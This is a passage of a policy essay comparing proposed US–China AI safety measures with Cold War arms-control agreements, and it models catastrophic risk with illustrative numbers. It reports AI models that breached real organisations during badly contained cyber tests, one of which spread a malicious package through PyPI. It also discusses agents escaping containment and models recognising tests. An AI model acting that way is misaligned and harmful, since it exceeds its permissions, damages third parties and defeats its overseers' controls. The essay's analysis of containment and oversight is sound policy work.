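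These rules work among people who trust one another, and Washington would not put Chinese officials in a trusted tier. Testing a secret model with secret questions would also require one side to expose its secret, because either the questions go to the owner's computers or the model goes to the tester's. A sealed machine that both sides had inspected could run the test and report only the score. OpenMined, a non-profit, ran a small trial of this idea with Anthropic and the British institute. Around 2000, American, Russian and IAEA engineers worked on a similar device for checking nuclear warheads, which showed only a green or red light. No government has yet trusted such a machine with a frontier model.

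### Tests that cause incidents

To find out whether an agent can attack a network, testers have to let it try. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic traced its cases back to April. In one, its model Mythos 5 created a malicious software package that reached PyPI, a public library of Python code, and ran on 15 systems.

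Shared evaluation could add to this danger. Several countries would connect equipment that none of them fully controlled, and even the network's carefully planned exercise had faulty test machines. If a model with its safeguards removed escaped from a joint American and Chinese test into a third country, both governments would have to explain the escape.

The usual reply is that testers should build better containment. On 16 October the American agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for doing so, which The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises. Under these practices, testers should give an agent as little access as possible and let it reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.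 A company should not start or resume a test until its leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that breach their operator's controls, and a control near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Washington could offer these definitions to Beijing for the incident channel, which has no agreed threshold. They don't cover an agent that an outsider hijacks with hidden instructions, because it counts as instructed, even though a foreign victim would see the same intrusion.

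Better containment reduces the danger of testing but does not remove it, and OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents in July. A stronger argument for testing is that an agent that escapes from a test would probably also have caused trouble in ordinary use, where fewer people are watching, so testing less would not fix the fault. Some companies have still had to choose between testing and avoiding its risks, as Anthropic did when it halted outside cyber tests.

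Governments could also warn each other before risky tests. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have notified each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Before an AI test, a government could tell others when it would run and which internet addresses it would use. These notices would be easy to send, though a government might hesitate to reveal how often it tests cyberweapons.

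### Results without consequences

Sharing a test result does not oblige anyone to act unless a rule sets the consequences of failure. The network has no power over any company, and Britain cannot stop an American company from releasing a model. The American centre lacks permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it have not passed. Even the White House accord expects companies to fix the faults that auditors find but does not specify which faults should delay a release.

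A government can still act when it dislikes an evaluation result. According to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models when it judged them unsafe for release. But it had no published standard for doing so, so neither other companies nor Beijing could predict when it would use the controls again.

Defenders of shared evaluation reply that measurement usually has to come before rules. The seismologists' 1984 trial imposed no obligations, and the treaty that used their work came twelve years later. Negotiators are also unlikely to agree on a limit for what models may do until both sides trust the same test. Meanwhile, each government could use the results in its own decisions, and a company might delay a model that two countries' testers had found dangerous.

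This reply is reasonable, but AI developers release new frontier models every few months, so a method that takes ten years to mature would be testing very different systems by the end. Companies have little reason to distort their scores when nothing depends on them. If a failed test could block a release, a company would gain by training its model to pass, and its government might prefer not to look too closely. A binding test would therefore need the deep access that rivals are least willing to give. The version that Washington and Beijing could start soon would mostly teach them how to evaluate models.

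## How much catastrophic risk the measures would remove

Nobody can compare the next twenty years with and without an incident line, so estimates of what the AI measures would achieve have to start from older partial agreements. Two of those have numerical data. For the 1963 test ban, there are figures for explosions, radiation doses and warheads. For a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, there are counts of dangerous encounters, which are much less reliable.

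### After the 1963 test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had set off 457 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or under water by the end of 1963, and they set off none there after that. They then exploded about 1,200 devices underground, roughly twice the number of all their earlier tests. These counts come from the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), which updated a table by a Swedish peace research institute.

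| Country | All tests to the end of 1963 | Of these, in the air or under water | All tests after 1963 | Of these, in the air or under water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 349 | 217 | 683 | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 219 | 494 | 0 |
| Britain | 23 | 21 | 22 | 0 |
| France | 9 | 4 | 201 | 46 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 45 | 23 |

France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Their tests had a much smaller total yield than the ones that had stopped. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts all French and Chinese atmospheric tests at about 32 million tons of TNT, compared with 247 million for Soviet ones.

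The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from weapons tests fell from about 0.11 millisieverts at its peak in 1963 to about 0.005 by the end of the century. The peak was roughly a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because Moscow and Washington had just carried out 175 open-air tests in 1961 and 1962, a pace neither was likely to keep up. Underground tests can also release fallout. According to the United Nations, the amount is negligible if the explosion is fully contained but can be large if it vents to the surface.

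The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the treaty, but their combined stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. The United States had about 28,000 warheads in 1963, peaked at about 31,000 in 1967 and then slowly cut back. The Soviet Union went from about 4,000 in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists, whose Soviet figures are estimates. Warhead counts are a crude measure of danger. Many of the newer American weapons were smaller than the ones they replaced, but they were also more accurate, and designers used underground tests to perfect the warheads for multiple-warhead missiles.

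The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 on condition that the government run a vigorous underground testing programme, keep its weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume open-air tests. Kennedy agreed to these conditions.

The treaty probably still saved many lives. In 1991 an international association of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons estimated that open-air tests would eventually cause about 2.4 million cancer deaths, on the disputed assumption that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses. Further decades of testing at the 1962 rate would have added many more. But these are deaths from the tests themselves, and the treaty had no obvious effect on the chance of nuclear war, except perhaps through the few years of better relations that followed.

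### After the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The agreement on incidents at sea is closer to what Washington and Beijing are now discussing, because it dealt with accidents between rivals who did not intend to end their rivalry. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, and in 1967 warships from the two navies collided in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The damage was a few dents, but *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) recounts that Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that instructions to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. The Soviet navy's commander replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if ships began shooting whenever they collided.

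The United States proposed talks in April 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed an agreement in May 1972. Under its rules, a ship that follows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, shine lights on the other ship's bridge or hinder a ship that is launching aircraft. A navy with a complaint takes it to the other side's naval attaché, and admirals from both countries meet every year to review the complaints.

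The usual evidence that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, as Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, took the figures from an article by a retired admiral and does not explain what counted as an incident. The figures also fit badly with David Winkler's standard history of the subject, which lists just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including Chinese ones, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*. At 40 a year, the two navies would have passed 300 before 1980. Either the two counts use different definitions or incidents later fell much further.

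Even a reliable count would not show that the agreement caused the fall. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons why Moscow wanted the agreement. Both sides feared that an incident could escalate, the Soviet navy had started to do the same kind of surveillance as the American one, and relations were improving. Any of these could have made captains more careful even without an agreement. The agreement also followed a run of unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. Nearly all the testimony is American. McKinney (2019), in a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, points out that the book uses almost no Russian sources, so nobody can tell whether Soviet officers thought the Americans had behaved any better.

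Events after relations soured are better evidence than the count, because the improving relations of the early 1970s can't explain them. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the American navy complained of eight incidents around one of its ships, the USS *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how senior officers considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". In return, the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers.

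Later that year the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the interference ended, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). These are the recollections of American officers, who had reason to be proud of the agreement, but they describe specific complaints that got results at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

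The agreement had limits that matter for AI. It covered the high seas, so it did not settle what warships could do near a disputed coast. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones that were sailing through waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. The admirals discussed the collisions frankly at their next meeting, and in 1989 the two governments settled the dispute over passage.

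The 1972 rules also came after the deadliest period. McKinney writes that more than a hundred airmen died in the 1950s, when American planes flew along and sometimes inside Soviet borders to find radar stations. The most dangerous flights became rarer after 1960, once satellites could do part of the job. This change in technology probably saved more lives than the rules did.

The United States and China signed a looser agreement in 1998, which set up consultations but no detailed rules. It did not prevent the collision near Hainan three years later. Redden and Saunders doubt that better rules would have helped, because China regarded American surveillance near its coast as illegitimate and used risky manoeuvres to discourage it. Pedrozo adds that much of the later harassment came from fishing boats and civilian patrol ships, which an agreement between navies would not cover. An AI agreement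 between governments has a similar gap if it leaves out the companies that run the agents.

### Three paths to catastrophe

AI could lead to catastrophe in at least three ways. A war could start because one side misread an AI incident or relied on an automated warning. Someone could use AI to cause mass death, for example with a biological weapon. Or AI systems could escape human control. The narrow measures would address some of these risks much more than others.

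| Measure | War through misreading or automated launch | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident line and duty to report | Considerable, if the message arrives in time and the other side believes it | Some, through warnings about terrorists or criminals | A little, since news of one escape helps others look for the same fault |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Considerable at the decision, much less at the warning step | None | A little, by keeping a faulty system away from the weapons |
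| Limits on training and deployment | A little | Some, if they cover weapons design and published weights | Potentially the most, but internal use is hard to check and neither government has accepted a limit |
| Shared evaluation | A little, by showing each side what the other's models do | Some, if a dangerous result delays a release | Some, if the model does not recognise the test and somebody acts on the result |

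Washington and Beijing have made the most progress in the first column and the top two rows. Starting there requires the smallest concessions, for the same reasons the hotline required few in 1963. The limit on training and deployment is the entry most likely to matter for loss of control, but it would require the largest concessions from both governments.

Some entries depend on wording that nobody has settled. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that a ban on AI launch decisions should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons, because most of Kennedy's advisers wanted such a strike in October 1962. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi would not cover these strikes, though Bessent's broader phrase "major military actions" might.

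### A model with invented numbers

The record at sea suggests how to turn such a table into an estimate. The share of a risk that an agreement removes is its coverage (the share of the risk that arises in situations the rules apply to) times compliance (how often the parties do what they promised) times effectiveness (how often keeping the promise averts the harm). The 1972 agreement had decent compliance but did not cover coastal waters.

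Suppose that over the next twenty years, with no agreements, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent through war, 2 per cent through misuse and 5 per cent through loss of control. All the numbers here are illustrative, and no evidence establishes them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that analysts still need to work out in detail how a mistake by an AI system might start a war. McNamara notes that some experts see little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence. Others would call 5 per cent absurdly low.

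| Path | Risk without agreements | Coverage | Compliance | Effectiveness | Share removed | Risk with agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Misuse | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 10% | 1.8% |
| Loss of control | 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6% | 4.7% |

Coverage of war is only a half because the Washington–Beijing channel excludes Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which could also misread an incident. Compliance on war is high because neither side gains much by breaking the rules. Effectiveness against misuse is low because a warning helps only if somebody has noticed the plot. For loss of control, coverage is low because much of the danger arises inside companies, and compliance is middling because limits on training slow down whoever follows them.

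If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them without agreements is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.922, which leaves a total risk of about 7.8 per cent. With the agreements, the chance is 0.992 × 0.982 × 0.953, or about 0.928, and the risk is about 7.2 per cent. The agreements together remove roughly two thirds of a percentage point, or about a twelfth of the total risk.

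That could still be well worth having. If a catastrophe meant a billion deaths, cutting the risk by two thirds of a percentage point would save nearly seven million lives on average, and a telephone line and a few dozen officials cost almost nothing by comparison. But a benefit this small is easily lost. If the agreements made people complacent, governments might put off regulation and companies might spend less on containment. If the underlying risk of loss of control rose from 5 per cent to 5.7 per cent as a result, the gain would disappear, and an increase of that size, about a seventh, would be too small for anyone to measure.

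The side effect could also lower the risk, because a duty to report might alarm legislators, who would then make companies more careful. If the underlying risk fell from 5 to 4.3 per cent, the total would drop to about 6.5 per cent, and the benefit would roughly double. On these numbers, the agreements' effect on attitudes matters about as much as their direct effect.

Different starting risks change the picture a good deal. In the table below, the coverage, compliance and effectiveness figures stay as they were.

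| Starting risks: war, misuse, loss of control | Total without agreements | Total with agreements | Loss-of-control risk at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| 1%, 5%, 2% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| 5%, 2%, 1% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| 1%, 2%, 50% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

If war is the largest danger, the same agreements remove about 1.2 percentage points of risk, nearly twice as much as in the original case. Complacency would cancel that gain only if it more than doubled the risk of loss of control. Someone who thinks loss of control is as likely as not gets the largest reduction in percentage points, about three, but still faces a 48 per cent chance of disaster. So people can agree about how well an incident line works and still disagree about whether it is a serious answer.

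Improving the war measures further would not help much in the original case. Even if they removed the whole 1 per cent, the total would still be about 6.4 per cent. Perfect compliance with the war measures would take only about 0.05 points off the total, while doubling the coverage of loss of control from 0.3 to 0.6 would take off 0.3 points.

The model wrongly treats the dangers as independent. If an agent escaped into a foreign power grid, that loss of control could lead to a war, which an incident line might prevent. Counting such cases under loss of control would make the line look more useful against that danger than it does in the 6 per cent estimate. AI might also cause a catastrophe in ways that fit none of the three headings, and the agreements would probably do nothing about those.

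### The case that the measures treat symptoms

The public learns about AI danger mostly through incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the measures governments accept most easily are mostly about handling incidents. But the danger comes from companies and countries racing to build more capable models than they know how to control. Neither an incident line nor a promise about nuclear launch slows that race. Governments could run the incident line flawlessly for ten years while each generation of models became harder to supervise, much as the signatories of the test ban kept to it while building tens of thousands of warheads.

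Handling incidents well might even increase the risk of catastrophe. Alarm over escaped agents led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work this year. If officials had settled those escapes quietly over a secure line, the companies would have faced less pressure to stop. On this view, public incidents are useful warnings, and governments lose that benefit when they get good at resolving incidents out of public view.

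Some evidence suggests that partial agreements calm people down. The historian Paul Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), noted that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. The test ban came between the two polls, but so did the end of the Cuban crisis, and Boyer gives several other reasons for the long silence that followed, including the Vietnam War. The polls are consistent with false confidence, but they can't show how much of that confidence the treaty caused.

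Something similar may have happened at sea. After several quiet years, changes in American policy and strategy brought the two fleets into closer contact, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*. An agreement that makes close encounters safer also makes navies less worried about having more of them. Nobody has shown that the two navies reasoned this way. But a government that trusted its AI incident line might take more risks with agents in foreign networks, and a company with good containment might run more dangerous tests.

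### The case that they prevent catastrophes

Two governments that do not want to fight can still end up at war because one misreads the other's intentions, and an arrangement that corrects the mistake removes the cause. If Ford's suggestion had become policy before the next collision in 1967, that collision might have led to shots between nuclear powers. The 1972 rules made that kind of accident less likely without having to settle who should rule the seas.

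The best example of a person interrupting such a chain comes from the NATO exercise Able Archer in November 1983. NATO forces practised preparing a nuclear strike by putting dummy warheads on aircraft. Soviet intelligence could not tell that they were dummies, and Soviet commanders readied real warheads. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, saw those preparations, guessed the reason and advised against responding in kind. Brookings groups this case with Kennedy's choice of a blockade and Petrov's false alarm, and argues that software trained on the doctrine of the day might have escalated each time.

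That argument is uncertain because nobody knows what a hypothetical system would have done, and Brookings accepts that a very good one might have shown more restraint than some people would. The cases are also all ones where somebody held back, because a case where nobody did would have left no one to write about it. Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was in 1983, and Simon Miles has argued that the war scare is largely a myth. Still, a human-control pledge and a working hotline are inexpensive, and preventing a single nuclear war in a century would justify the effort of negotiating them.

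Modest agreements also tend to survive when ambitious ones fail. The United States and Russia now have no limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time since 1972. Yet in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) call the agreements to give notice of missile launches "durable and successful" and want more countries to join them. An agreement can last because it constrains nobody, but it has to exist during a crisis to be of any use. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, though how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

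These measures would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of an AI model. Their defenders can plausibly argue that reports and shared tests would warn governments sooner that something was going wrong, and that informed governments are more likely to act. But the agreements under discussion leave officials entirely free to decide what to do with the information. The case for the measures as prevention is therefore strong when the danger is a misunderstanding between two governments, but much weaker when a model could cause a disaster even if they understood each other perfectly.

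### The risks of a pooled project

If the narrow measures leave most of the loss-of-control risk in place, a joint project might reduce that risk further, since its members would have less reason to rush. But it would also bring dangers that the present rivalry limits, so a fair comparison has to count both effects.

Concentration of power is the most serious risk. A project that had the only advanced AI, and the authority to stop everyone else from building it, would give whoever controlled the project an advantage that no other state or company could match. The member governments might use it against excluded countries, or each might use it to watch and manage its own citizens with the others' consent. A small group inside the project might take it over. Voting rules and courts could guard against this, but they work partly because the losing side can resist, and here it might not be able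 to. In 1946 Soviet leaders did not trust an authority with a Western majority to own uranium plants, and an authority over advanced AI would control far more of ordinary life.

How much risk the measures would remove depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. The comparison below includes permanent rule by a small group of people using AI, which most people would consider a disaster. A definition limited to humans losing control of AI would leave this out.

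Pooling would also create a single point of failure. If the joint project adopted a flawed method for keeping its models obedient, every advanced model in the world would have the same flaw. A single theft could give the thief all of the project's technology. Hugging Face, an outsider, was the first to disclose July's break-in. A single project would leave fewer outsiders able to notice such incidents, and perhaps no rival model strong enough to help contain an escape.

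If five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9 per cent. A single project with a 2.5 per cent chance would be safer than all five together. Having fewer projects is safer if the first failure would be fatal, but having several is an advantage if other developers could notice the failure and help to recover from it.

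Designers could reduce the problem by putting two or three independent laboratories inside the joint project. The United States has had two competing nuclear weapons laboratories since 1952, and their scientists review each other's designs. The same arrangement for AI would catch some errors, but it would also bring back a little of the competition.

The model can be extended to cover pooling, again with invented numbers. Suppose a joint project halves the risk of misuse to 1 per cent and the risk of loss of control to 2.5 per cent. The risk of war stays at 1 per cent, because the pool removes one source of conflict but adds another, the use of force against countries that build AI secretly. Concentration of power adds a new risk of 2 per cent. The total is about 6.4 per cent, compared with 7.2 per cent for the narrow agreements. The pool would be worse than the narrow agreements if the risk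 from concentration of power were above about 2.9 per cent, and worse than no agreement if it were above about 3.6 per cent.

Those figures assume that the pool holds together. If it broke up because a member had been running a secret project, the race would resume with more suspicion than before. If the total risk in that case were 10 per cent, the pool would need about a 78 per cent chance of lasting to reduce risk as much as the narrow agreements. That would be an optimistic estimate, since Washington and Beijing have not even agreed which incidents deserve a warning. A pool among close allies might well last, but it would not ease the rivalry with China.

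A partial agreement can lead to a deeper one or take its place. The first yearly meeting under the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea led to a protocol that extended it to merchant ships. The 1963 partial test ban treaty removed much of the public pressure for a full test ban, which states did not adopt for another 33 years. The difference may be that the 1972 agreement required US and Soviet admirals to meet every year and review complaints, while the 1963 treaty had no such routine. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest AI agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. A fixed yearly review of incidents would make that more likely.
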